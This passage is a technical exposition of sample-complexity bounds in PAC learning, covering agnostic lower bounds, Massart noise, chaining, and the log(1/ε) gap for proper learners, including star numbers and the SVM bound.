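When n is below roughly d/L*, this choice of c is no longer available, because a bias can't exceed 1/2. The adversary can return to p = 1/n and use coins that are far from fair. The sample misses each rare point with probability of about 1/e, as in the realizable case, so the excess error is of order d/n. Together, the two cases give a lower bound of order

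√(L*d/n) + d/n.

The constants in the original theorem are much smaller than these estimates. For large n, the bound is √(L*(d − 1)/(8n)) times a factor that approaches e⁻⁴, which makes the bound about 37 times smaller than the normal approximation. For n up to 2(d − 1)/L*, the bound is 2(d − 1)/n times a factor that approaches e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. This factor is so small because the proof sets p = 8/n, which makes a sample unlikely to miss the rare points. With p = 1/n instead, the argument above gives about (d − 1)/(4en) for n up to (d − 1)/(4L*). Devroye and Lugosi note that the constants could be tightened, but that the expressions would be more complicated.

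All distributions in the family have the same L*, so telling the learner the value of L* doesn't help it.

When L* is very close to 1/2, the bound applies only to large samples. If L* = 0.49, a learner that predicts by tossing a fair coin has error 0.5, so its excess error is 0.01 without any data. The theorem accounts for this by requiring n to be at least (d − 1)/(2L*(1 − 2L*)²), which is about 2,550(d − 1) here. The total probability of the rare points can't exceed 1, so the bias c can be at most 0.01, and a bias that small is the most harmful choice only when the sample is large.

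### From excess error to sample size

Setting each term of the bound equal to ε and solving for n gives a minimum of order

L*d/ε² + d/ε.

The two terms are equal when ε = L*. Here are their values for d = 10 and L* = 0.01, ignoring constants and the confidence term:

| ε | L*d/ε² | d/ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
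| 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,100,000 |

When the best achievable error is 1 percent, a learner allowed an error of 11 percent needs about as many examples as if some hypothesis were perfect, but if it has to get down to 1.1 percent, the noise determines how many it needs. A fixed relative accuracy also takes more examples as L* shrinks. With ε = L*/10, the noise term is 100d/L*, which is 1,000d examples at L* = 0.1 and 10,000d at L* = 0.01.

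Comparing two hypotheses explains the form of this expression. A learner choosing between the best hypothesis and one whose error is larger by ε can use only the examples on which they disagree. If they disagree with probability q, there are about nq such examples among n. The better hypothesis makes nε more correct predictions on average, and this difference fluctuates by about √(nq), so it stands out from the fluctuations once n reaches about q/ε². Two hypotheses can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so q is at most 2L* + ε. Substituting this bound gives 2L*/ε² + 1/ε, the same two terms with d = 1.

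Devroye and Lugosi also give bounds on the probability of failure. For ε ≤ L* ≤ 1/4, every learner needs at least

(L*/(4ε²)) log(1/(4δ))

examples. The proof pairs each pattern of signs with its opposite. A label that is the better choice under one pattern is the worse choice under the other, so no rule can do well under both.

Their bound with d in it has a weakness. It is a small constant times L*(d − 1) times the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/δ². For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the smaller one is 400 instead of a million. The loss comes from bounding the expected excess error by ε + δ, which allows for an excess error of 1 whenever the learner fails. In this family, though, the excess error is never more than 2cq, so the conversion used for the uniform family works here too and removes the 1/δ². Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, point out this repair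 and state the combined result. Within the usual limits on L*, every learner has, with probability at least δ under some distribution, an excess error of at least a constant times

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

They also construct a learner that attains this bound up to constants.

### Fixed labels that no hypothesis fits

In this family L* is positive because the labels are random. L* can also be positive because H is too simple, even if every input has one correct label, as when a detailed scan determines whether an abnormality is present. When every input has one correct label, the 1/ε² rate applies to improper learners only on classes of infinite diameter, but it can apply to proper learners on much simpler classes.

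Suppose there are two inputs, a with label 1 and b with label 0, and H contains only the rules "always 1" and "always 0". One of the inputs has probability 1/2 + c and the other 1/2 − c. A proper learner has to find out which input is more common. This is the two-coin problem again, with the randomness in the inputs instead of the labels, so it needs about 1/ε² examples. An improper learner can memorize both labels, usually after a handful of examples.

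With d such pairs, and hypotheses that give both points in a pair the same label but choose that label independently for each pair, the VC dimension is d. A proper learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, while memorizing the labels of all 2d points takes about d/ε. Ben-David and Urner (2014) proved in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* that such separations exist. They also showed that for every d, some classes can be learned from roughly d/ε examples, so the VC dimension alone no longer determines the sample complexity.

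For improper learners, the number of examples depends on the diameter K, which is 2 in the example with a and b. The 2014 upper bound was about K/ε. The learner with which Ben-David and colleagues reduced K to its cube root combines two methods. It repeats the memorized label on every input it has seen and uses an ERM hypothesis everywhere else. For fixed δ, its sample size is of order

K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε

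up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better.

The lower bound extends the argument about fake noise and memorization from two hypotheses to d hidden directions. One common point again has most of the probability. The other K points form d equal blocks and share a small total probability q of about ε/c. Each hypothesis is constant on every block, and the adversary's coins within a block are all biased in the same hidden direction.

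As with two hypotheses, memorized labels don't make up for wrong directions while n is below about c²K/ε. But the learner now has to work out d directions instead of one, and it can't do so while nqc² is below about d, which means n below about d/(cε). The two limits are equal at c = (d/K)^(1/3), where both are K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε. Averaging over the coin tosses then shows that the learner fails on at least one fixed labelling.

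For d = 10, K = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this gives a bias of 0.1, a rare region of probability 0.1 and a minimum of about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. The minimum would be d/ε² = 100,000 with random labels and d/ε = 1,000 with a perfect hypothesis. The 2014 upper bound of K/ε is 1,000,000 here, so it doesn't improve on the ordinary agnostic bound.

Fixed labels reduce the rate only when ε is below about (d/K)^(1/3), which is 0.1 in this example, because d/ε² is the smaller of the two expressions for larger ε. This threshold goes to zero as K grows, which fits the earlier result that classes of infinite diameter can keep the 1/ε² rate at every accuracy.

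Apart from degenerate cases, Ben-David and colleagues prove a lower bound of order K^(1/3)log(1/δ)^(2/3)/ε for every class of finite diameter, provided that ε is small enough and log(1/δ) is at most K. The K^(1/3) growth therefore isn't limited to specially built classes, and only the additional factor of d^(2/3) depends on the class.

Even if the diameter is infinite, part of a class can still need few examples to learn. Suppose the inputs are nine isolated points and an infinite block, and H contains every hypothesis that is constant on the block. The VC dimension of H is 10, but the adversary can imitate noise only on the block, and the learner can memorize the labels of the isolated points. The number of examples therefore grows like 1/ε² plus a term of order 1/ε, up to logarithms, instead of 10/ε².

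More generally, the 2014 lower bound depends on how many arbitrarily large sets H can label independently, with all points in a set given the same label. The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues instead uses the smallest VC dimension that H can be reduced to by changing each hypothesis at a bounded number of points. Both numbers are 1 in this example, but it is an open question whether they are always equal.

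### Noise that stays away from a fair coin

The label noise in the clinic example differs from that in the hard family. The more likely label has probability 0.9 at every marker value, so any cutoff that disagrees with the best one on a sizeable share of patients is clearly worse.

*Massart noise*, also called bounded noise, makes this into a general assumption. At every input x, the probabilities of the two labels differ by at least h, and the rule that always picks the more likely label belongs to H. In the clinic h is 0.8. At h = 1 some hypothesis in H is perfect, and at h = 0 there is no limit on the noise. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, prove that for every class with 2 ≤ d ≤ n, the minimax expected excess error is at least a constant times the smaller of

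√(d/n) and d/(nh).

In sample size, the second expression is d/(hε). There is no 1/ε² term for fixed h, however large L* is.

The disagreement argument also explains this rate. If a hypothesis disagrees with the best one on a region of probability q, its excess error is at least hq. A hypothesis with excess error ε therefore has q ≤ ε/h, and telling it apart from the best one takes about q/ε² examples, which is at most 1/(hε).

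For the adversary, the assumption sets a minimum on the bias c, whereas a small L* limits the rare probability q when the coins are nearly fair. In either case the hidden signs are hard to learn as long as qc² is at most about d/n, and the excess error is of order qc. The table shows what the adversary can do under each assumption, with constants ignored and an example for d = 10 and n = 10,000:

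| Assumption | Rare probability q | Bias c | Excess error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | √(d/n) | √(d/n) | 0.032 |
| L* = 0.01 | L* | √(d/(nL*)) | √(L*d/n) | 0.0032 |
| Massart noise with h = 0.5 | d/(nh²) | h | d/(nh) | 0.002 |
| L* = 0 | d/n | 1 | d/n | 0.001 |

Massart and Nédélec compare the two kinds of assumption in a case where the more likely label has probability 3/4 at every input, so L* is 1/4 and h is 1/2. A bound based on L* alone is of order √(d/n), while the bound based on h is of order d/n, roughly the square of the first. In the clinic example, with d = 1 and ε = 0.001, the formula with L* = 0.1 gives about 101,000 examples, and d/(hε) gives 1,250.

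Neither assumption implies the other. Devroye and Lugosi's family can have L* = 0.01 while the labels at its rare points are almost fair coin flips, so h is close to zero.

Fixed labels satisfy the noise part of Massart's condition perfectly, since one label has probability 1 at every input. But learning can still require 1/ε² examples when the diameter is infinite, because the other part of the condition, that the best possible rule belongs to H, fails. When it fails, two hypotheses can disagree on a large region, each be wrong on about half of it, and have nearly equal errors, even if the noise at each input is limited.

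Requiring the same h at every input is a strong assumption. Alexandre Tsybakov used a weaker one that allows some inputs to have nearly fair labels if such inputs are rare. It asks that a hypothesis which disagrees with the best one on a region of probability q have excess error of at least (hq)^θ, for some θ ≥ 1. Then q is at most ε^(1/θ)/h, and the disagreement argument gives a sample size of order

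(d/h)(1/ε)^(2 − 1/θ).

This is d/(hε) at θ = 1. The exponent of 1/ε is 1.5 at θ = 2 and approaches 2 as θ grows. Massart and Nédélec prove that ERM achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor if H contains the rule that always picks the more likely label.

Under Massart noise, that factor is 1 + log(nh²/d). Whether it is necessary depends on the class. If H consists of all labellings of d points, ERM doesn't incur it. For half-spaces in d ≥ 2 dimensions, Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound that includes the logarithm. It applies to learners that output a half-space, provided h ≥ √(d/n). The bound also contains a factor of 1 − h, so it is zero when some half-space makes no errors, and they leave open whether the 1 − h can be removed. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and h = 0.5, the logarithmic factor is about 6.5.

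## Where the log(1/ε) factor in upper bounds comes from and when it can be removed

The classical upper bounds come from analysing ERM. Its excess error is at most ε if every hypothesis's sample error is within ε/2 of its true error. In that case, the hypothesis ERM picks has a true error at most ε/2 above its sample error, and its sample error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis, which is at most L* + ε/2.

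For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation above ε/2 by 2e^(−nε²/2). If H is finite, the *union bound* adds up these probabilities, which multiplies the bound by the number of hypotheses. This sum is useless for cutoffs because there are infinitely many of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting labellings instead of hypotheses.

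### Counting labellings on two samples

Their proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of n examples, often called a ghost sample, which the learner never sees. Suppose some hypothesis's error rate on the real sample differs from its true error by more than η. If nη² ≥ 2, then by Chebyshev's inequality its error rate on the ghost sample is within η/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, its error rates on the two samples differ by more than η/2. So the probability that any hypothesis's error rate on the real sample is off by more than η is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis's error rates on the two samples differ by more than η/2. This second probability involves only the hypotheses' errors on the 2n sampled points, not their true errors.

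We now toss a fair coin for each i and, on heads, swap the ith real example with the ith ghost example. The swaps don't affect any probabilities, because all the examples come from the same distribution. We then hold the 2n examples fixed, so that only the coins are random. For one hypothesis, the difference between the two error rates is an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds η/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nη²/8). Two hypotheses that label all 2n points alike have the same difference, so the union bound only has to cover the distinct labellings that H produces on those points.

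The *Sauer–Shelah lemma*, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published in 1972, limits their number. On m ≥ d points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d

labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For ten points this gives 11 for cutoffs and 56 for intervals, which are the exact numbers. The proof removes one point and looks at the labellings of the other m − 1. Some of these extend to the removed point in both ways, so they count twice. If the labellings that count twice shattered d points, H would shatter those d points together with the removed one, which is impossible. They therefore have VC dimension at most d − 1. The maximum number of labellings for m and d is thus at most the sum of the maxima for (m − 1, d) and (m − 1, d − 1), and the binomial sums follow the same recursion.

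For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the lemma allows about 2 × 10²⁷ labellings of the 2,000 points, out of roughly 10⁶⁰² conceivable ones. Putting the steps together, the probability that some hypothesis is off by more than η is at most

4(2en/d)^d e^(−nη²/8).

With η = ε/2, this is at most δ when

n ≥ (32/ε²)(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)).

The sample size n appears on both sides of the inequality. Since n/d must be at least of order 1/ε², ln(n/d) is at least about 2 ln(1/ε). If n = K(d/ε²) ln(1/ε), then ln(n/d) is 2 ln(1/ε) + ln K + ln ln(1/ε), so a large enough constant K satisfies the inequality for small ε. The log(n/d) from the count of labellings therefore becomes a log(1/ε) factor in the sample size. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 4,000 and ln(1/ε) is 3.0, so the logarithm about triples the number of examples, ignoring constants.

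With the constants included and δ = 0.05, the inequality requires about 1.8 million examples. Devroye and colleagues use David Pollard's variant of the proof, which discards the ghost sample after the swaps and counts labellings on only n points. This variant is easier to read, but the exponent is four times smaller, and their sample-size formula gives 28 million. A 1982 inequality of Devroye counts labellings on n² points, which roughly doubles the logarithm of the count, but it has the best possible exponent, −2nη², and reduces the requirement to about 190,000.

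The same count produces the logarithm in the realizable bound, where some hypothesis makes no errors. In this case, ERM can fail only if some hypothesis makes no errors on the real sample but at least nε/2 on the ghost sample. If we shuffle the 2n examples at random, the chance that all of these errors land in the ghost half is at most 2^(−nε/2). The union bound multiplies this by (2en/d)^d. Since n is of order d/ε up to the logarithm, ln(n/d) is again about ln(1/ε).

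### What the union bound wastes

The bound is loose because it adds up the failure probabilities as if each labelling could fail separately, when many labellings are almost identical and fail together. The count of labellings isn't the source of the looseness, since it is exact for cutoffs on distinct points.

Cutoffs show how large the loss is. Pollard's variant gives every example a random sign, +1 or −1, and has to control, for each hypothesis, the sum of the signs of the examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. When the cutoff moves past one example, that example switches between right and wrong, so the sum goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. The n + 1 sums are therefore the successive positions of a random walk with n steps.

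For N sums of at most n signs each, the union bound estimates the expected maximum as √(2n ln N). The table compares this with the expected highest point of the walk above its start:

| Examples n | Union-bound estimate | Highest point of the walk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 429 | 79 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,257 | 797 | 6.6 |

The walk reaches about 0.8√n, with no logarithm. The union-bound estimate would be nearly right for n + 1 independent sums, but neighbouring positions of the walk differ by only 1.

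Statisticians had known since 1956 that the logarithm is unnecessary in this case. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the observed and true probabilities of falling below a threshold. Massart sharpened the result in 1990, showing that this gap exceeds η with probability at most 2e^(−2nη²). As Devroye and colleagues present it, this bound has the same form as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound but without the factor that counts labellings. It is also exactly Hoeffding's bound for a single threshold, so covering all thresholds at once does not weaken the bound.

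### Chaining

*Chaining* extends this improvement to every class of finite VC dimension. It approximates each hypothesis at finer and finer scales and applies the union bound separately at each scale.

For the random walk, divide the n steps into two blocks of n/2, divide each of those in half, and so on. The steps up to any given position form a union of blocks with at most one block from each level, apart from at most one leftover step. (The binary expansion of the position says which blocks to use.) At level j there are 2^j blocks of n/2^j steps, so the largest block sum is at most about √(2(n/2^j) ln 2^j):

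| Level | Blocks | Steps per block | Largest block sum, divided by √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | n/2 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | n/4 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 8 | n/8 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 32 | n/32 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | n/1,024 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | n/1,048,576 | 0.005 |

Summing this over all levels gives less than 4.9√n for every n. The fine levels contain many blocks, but each block is so short that even the largest block sum is small. Blocks within a level don't overlap, so their sums are independent and the union bound loses little.

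For n below about 150,000, the plain union bound gives a smaller estimate than chaining. Chaining improves how the estimate scales with n, but it introduces a constant that can outweigh this improvement until n is large.

A general class has no natural order, so we use distance instead of position. Let the distance between two hypotheses be the fraction of sample points on which they disagree. At each scale u = 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, we choose as many hypotheses as possible that are pairwise more than u apart. Every hypothesis in H is then within u of a chosen one, since otherwise we could have added it. This gives each hypothesis a chain of approximations, one at each scale. Its approximations at scales u and u/2 disagree on at most 1.5u of the sample, so the step between them contributes a fluctuation of only about √(u/n) to the error rate.

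How many hypotheses can be more than u apart? David Haussler answered this in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991). Among labellings of n points from a class of VC dimension d, at most

(cn/(k + d))^d

can differ pairwise on at least k points, for some constant c. At k = 1 this is the Sauer–Shelah bound up to the constant. At k = un it is at most (c/u)^d, which no longer depends on n. The section on *Shallow Packings* in a set of lecture notes gives a geometric analogy: a d-dimensional box of side n has room for at most about (n/k)^d points that are at least k apart. Classes of VC dimension d behave much like d-dimensional space in this respect.

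The number of possible links at scale u is at most the product of two such counts, and its logarithm is of order d log(c/u). The largest link at that scale thus contributes about √(u d log(c/u)/n), and the sum over scales is

√(d/n) · Σ √(u log(c/u)), with u = 1, 1/2, 1/4, ….

Each halving of u shrinks √u by a factor of 1.41 but adds only a constant to the logarithm, so the sum converges. Textbooks usually write it as an integral over s = √u. Up to constants, this is

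√(d/n) ∫₀¹ √(ln(1/s)) ds.

The integrand goes to infinity as s approaches zero, but slowly enough that its integral is finite, equal to √π/2, or about 0.886. The resulting bound is proportional to √(d/n), with no logarithm.

The best packing bound before Haussler's was ((cn/k) log(n/k))^d. It also suffices to remove the logarithm from the agnostic bound, because its extra log factor adds only a log log(1/u) term under the square root and the integral still converges. Haussler's result improves the constant.

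The integral bounds the expected deviation. To control the probability of failure as well, we divide the permitted deviation ε among the scales, giving scale 2^(−j) a share proportional to √((j + 1)/2^j). The exponent in Hoeffding's inequality for one link is then proportional to nε²(j + 1), and the logarithm of the number of links grows like d(j + 1). If n is a large enough multiple of d/ε², the exponent exceeds this logarithm at every scale, and the failure probabilities at successive scales shrink geometrically. Adding a multiple of log(1/δ)/ε² examples brings the sum of these probabilities below δ.

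### The agnostic upper bound without the logarithm

Kenneth Alexander removed the log(n) in 1984, but his bound on the expected largest deviation, as Devroye and colleagues derive it, has a logarithm of d instead and is of order √(d log d/n). Its constants are also so large that for d = 10 and ε = 0.05 it gives a sample size of about 790 million, compared with 28 million from the formula with log(1/ε). Alexander's bound gives the smaller sample size only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸².

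The sharp result came ten years later from Talagrand (1994), in *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, who adapted a method for bounding the maximum of a Gaussian process. For a class of VC dimension d, the probability that some hypothesis is off by more than η is at most

(c/(√n η)) · (cnη²/d)^d · e^(−2nη²)

for a universal constant c. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound contains (2en/d)^d, so its exponential has to overcome a factor that grows with n/d. In Talagrand's bound, n/d appears only multiplied by η². Write nη² = Kd. The last two factors are then (cKe^(−2K))^d, which is small once K is a large enough constant, however small η is. No logarithm of 1/η enters.

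ERM therefore achieves the agnostic rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which matches the biased-coin lower bound. Long (1999) gave a simpler proof of this sample size in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, a paper mostly about distributions that change over time. In the agnostic setting, the log(1/ε) factor came from the union bound, and a better analysis removed it without changing ERM or allowing improper hypotheses.

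Explicit constants from chaining are still large. Mathiasen and colleagues bound the expected maximum of the signed sums, with labels written as ±1, by 60√(dn). The union bound gives √(2dn ln(en/d)), which is smaller unless n/d exceeds e¹⁷⁹⁹, or about 10⁷⁸¹. Both are upper bounds, and the true maximum may be far below either. But for a real data set, the union bound will usually give a better guarantee, despite its logarithm.

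### When only nearby hypotheses matter

The √(d/n) bound is too pessimistic when L* is small, because it allows for hypotheses that disagree on most of the domain. As before, a hypothesis with excess error ε disagrees with the best one with probability at most r = 2L* + ε, so the difference between their empirical errors fluctuates by only about √(r/n).

Chaining can use this. Start every chain at the best hypothesis and include only hypotheses within distance r of it. The scales above r drop out, and since s is the square root of a distance, the integral now stops at √r:

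√(d/n) ∫₀^√r √(ln(1/s)) ds, which is of order √(r d log(1/r)/n).

If the integrand were constant, stopping at √r would multiply the area by √r. But the integrand is tallest near zero, and that is the part that remains:

| r | Integral from 0 to √r | √r times the full integral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.280 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.089 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0236 | 0.0089 | 2.7 |
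| 0.000001 | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 3.2 |

The ratio grows like √log(1/r). In the full integral, the largest fluctuations occur at coarse scales, where only a few hypotheses are far enough apart to count separately. After the restriction, the coarsest scale is r, where Haussler's bound allows (c/r)^d hypotheses. The first links alone contribute √(r d log(1/r)/n), and the finer scales add only a constant factor.

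Setting this equal to ε gives a sample size of order

r d log(1/r)/ε², with r = 2L* + ε.

If L* is a constant such as 0.2, the logarithm is a constant too and the result is d/ε². If L* = 0, then r = ε and the result is (d/ε) log(1/ε), which the union bound already gave in the 1980s, so chaining improves at most the constants in this case.

In between, it gains a lot. The union bound can also take a small L* into account. Devroye and colleagues quote a result of Vapnik in which the exponent is −nε²/(8(L* + ε)) but the count of labellings stays the same. Its sample size is of order r d log(n/d)/ε². Here are the two logarithmic factors for L* = 0.01, ignoring constants:

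| ε | r | Union bound, ln(n/d) | Chaining, ln(1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0201 | 17.4 | 3.9 |

As ε shrinks, the union bound factor keeps growing, while the chaining factor levels off at ln(1/(2L*)). So for any fixed L* > 0, chaining replaces log(1/ε) with log(1/L*) once ε is below L*.

Hanneke and colleagues state the corresponding guarantee for ERM. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess error is at most of order

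√(L*(d log(1/L*) + log(1/δ))/n) + (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

Both logarithmic factors multiply d but not the confidence term, because the confidence term doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses. ERM's guarantee exceeds the lower bound for a given L* by at most a factor of √log(1/L*) in the first term and log(n/d) in the second.

A related approach measures each deviation relative to the size of the quantity being estimated, so small errors need more precise estimates than large ones. *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001) determines, up to a constant factor, how many examples are needed to estimate a whole set of expectations this way. But estimating the error of every hypothesis is harder than learning, which only requires finding one good hypothesis.

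The logarithm also disappears if the near-best hypotheses are similar enough. Hanneke and colleagues observe that if any two of them disagree with probability at most about L*/log(1/L*), ERM's excess error is of order √(L*d/n). The restricted integral gives the same result, because r log(1/r) is then about L*. For L* = 0.01, any two near-best hypotheses must disagree on at most about 0.2 percent of examples, whereas two hypotheses with error 0.01 can disagree on as much as 2 percent.

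For some classes, (c/r)^d greatly overstates the number of well-separated hypotheses near the best one. If markers are spread evenly, all cutoffs within distance r of the best lie in an interval of length 2r, and at most four of them can be more than r/2 apart, however small r is. The first links then contribute only √(r/n), and the finer scales add a constant factor, so ERM on cutoffs has no logarithm even when L* = 0. For classes that do have about (1/r)^d well-separated hypotheses near the best one, we can't tell from the integral whether ERM needs the logarithm, because the integral gives only an upper bound.

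## The logarithmic gap when some hypothesis makes no errors

When L* = 0, the lower bound for every learner is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and the upper bound for ERM is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Chaining does not narrow this gap, which has been the same since 1989.

A learner is *consistent* if it outputs a hypothesis in H that makes no errors on the sample. The upper bound holds for every consistent learner, even one that always picks the worst such hypothesis. So the log(1/ε) factor could come from a loose proof, from a poor choice among these hypotheses, or from the requirement that the output be in H. For some classes, it comes from that requirement.

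### A hidden point among 101

Take 101 points and 101 hypotheses, each of which labels a different point 0 and the other 100 points 1. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis labels two points 0. Suppose the true hypothesis labels a hidden point 0, and the inputs are uniform on the other 100 points. The hidden point has probability zero, so every example has label 1.

A proper learner has to assign the label 0 to some point. Its error is zero if it picks the hidden point and 0.01 otherwise. The sample rules out only the points it contains, so the learner must guess among the rest. If the adversary chose the hidden point at random, all unseen points are equally likely to be the hidden one.

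To be certain, the learner has to see all 100 other points. The first new point takes one draw and the last takes 100 on average, so the average total is

100(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519.

This is the coupon collector's problem. Here is how the best proper learner does with a fixed number of examples:

| Examples | Average number of the 100 points still unseen | Chance of picking the hidden point |
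|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 3% |
| 200 | 13 | 7% |
| 300 | 4.9 | 20% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 500 | 0.7 | 73% |
| 700 | 0.09 | 96% |

For ε just below 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a proper learner needs about 685 examples.

An improper learner can label every point 1, which no hypothesis in H does. It never errs under these distributions, even without data. To work under other distributions too, it should switch to the matching hypothesis as soon as it sees a 0. With this rule, it fails only if the point labelled 0 has probability above ε and the sample doesn't include it, so 299 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

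With about 1/ε points instead of 100, a proper learner needs about (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/(2δ)))/ε examples, and the improper learner needs ln(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the proper learner needs about 115,000 examples and the improper learner needs about 30,000.

For larger d, suppose each hypothesis labels exactly d points 0. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and 510 points, let the inputs be uniform on the 500 points outside the hidden ten. Each of those 500 has probability 0.002, so the learner can wrongly label at most five of them 0 to keep its error within ε. If ten of the 500 are still unseen, the learner chooses its ten zeros from 20 candidates, and on average five are wrong. It takes about 1,930 draws on average to leave only ten unseen, and in general about (d/(2ε)) ln(1/(2ε)) draws to leave only d unseen.

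Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues use this argument in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) to prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which every proper learner needs at least a constant times (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, for ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100. They call the result "essentially folklore" because several people had found it without publishing it. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Auer and Ortner (2007) had already shown the weaker result that some consistent learners need the log(1/ε) factor.

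### Careless choices and the star number

If we add the hypothesis "always 1" to the 101-point class, a proper learner can output it. A consistent learner that instead labels an unseen point 0 has error 0.01 until it has seen all the points.

Intervals show the same difference. Suppose 1,000 inputs are drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1] and all have label 0, because the true interval lies where no inputs fall. Any interval that fits between two neighbouring examples is consistent with the sample. The largest gap between neighbours averages about 0.0075 in length, compared with 0.001 for a typical gap, and this ratio grows like ln n, where n is the number of examples. So the worst consistent learner has error about ln(n)/n.

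A better choice is the smallest interval that contains all the 1s in the sample. It errs on a new point only if that point would be the leftmost or rightmost 1 in the enlarged sample, so its average error is at most 2/(n + 1). The same idea works for any *intersection-closed* class, meaning that for any two hypotheses in the class, some hypothesis in the class labels 1 exactly the points that both label 1. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved that this learner needs no log(1/ε) factor on such classes. Auer and Ortner had posed this as an open problem, and Darnstädt proved it independently the same year.

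Whether every consistent learner can avoid the logarithm depends on the class's *star number* s, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in 2015. A star consists of a set of points and a central hypothesis such that, for each point, some hypothesis in H differs from the central one at that point and nowhere else in the set. The star number is the number of points in the largest star, or infinity if stars can be arbitrarily large.

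- The original 101-point class has s = 100. The central hypothesis puts its 0 on the one point outside the set.
- Cutoffs have s = 2. Moving a cutoff can flip just one point only if that point is the nearest one on either side.
- Intervals have infinite s. The central interval contains none of the points, and each of the others contains exactly one.
- Half-planes also have infinite s. If the points lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them.

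Hanneke proved that the worst consistent learner has an error of at most order

(d log(min(s, n)/d) + log(1/δ))/n,

and at least order (d + log(min(s, n)) + log(1/δ))/n under some distribution. If s is finite, every consistent learner therefore achieves the rate 1/n for a fixed class. If s is infinite, the worst ones only achieve log(n)/n. The two bounds differ in whether the logarithm multiplies d, and either can be the correct one, depending on the class.

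The star number s also determines the error rate under Massart noise, where the more likely label's probability exceeds the other's by at least h at every input. For fixed h below 1, Hanneke showed that the minimax excess error over all learners, including improper ones, falls like 1/n if s is finite and like log(n)/n otherwise. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose one of many rare points usually has label 0 and the others usually have label 1. With only a few noisy labels per point, some of the others will have mostly 0s by chance. The learner needs about log s labels at each point to identify the unusual one, compared with one label per point without noise.

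### Half-spaces without the logarithm

In the 101-point example, the obstacle for proper learners was that H lacked the hypothesis "always 1" but contained every hypothesis that differs from it at exactly one point. Bousquet and colleagues call this a *hollow star*, meaning a labelling of some points that H can't produce, although H produces every labelling that differs from it at exactly one of those points. The *hollow star number* is the number of points in the largest hollow star, which is 101 in the example.

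The hollow star number of half-planes is 4. If we label the corners of a square alternately 0 and 1, no straight line separates the labels, but a line can once we flip any one of them. For half-spaces in k dimensions, the number is k + 2. Under mild conditions on the class, a proper learner can avoid the log(1/ε) factor if and only if the hollow star number is finite. Half-spaces have an infinite star number, so a learner that outputs an arbitrary half-space consistent with the data can incur the factor, but one that chooses the half-space well avoids it.

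The *support vector machine* (SVM) makes such a choice. It outputs the half-space whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had bounded its average error without a logarithm, and in 1974 they essentially asked whether the bound also held with high probability. Bousquet and colleagues proved that it does, with a short argument:

- In k dimensions, at most ℓ = k + 1 examples determine the SVM's output. Deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged.
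- Cut the sample into 2ℓ blocks. Some choice of ℓ blocks contains all the determining examples, so training on these blocks alone gives the same half-space.
- The other half of the sample is then like a fresh test set, and the half-space makes no errors on it. For one fixed choice of blocks, a half-space with error above ε passes this test with probability at most about e^(−εn/2).
- There are fewer than 4^ℓ ways to choose the blocks, so the failure probability is at most about 4^ℓ e^(−εn/2).

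The classical union bound covers about (2en/d)^d labellings, but this one covers 4^ℓ cases however large n is, so the log(1/ε) factor does not appear. About (2/ε)(ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough.

This also answers the question Massart and Nédélec left open about half-spaces. The factor of 1 − h in their lower bound can't simply be dropped, because without it the bound would contradict the SVM's guarantee at h = 1.

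### Predicting one point at a time

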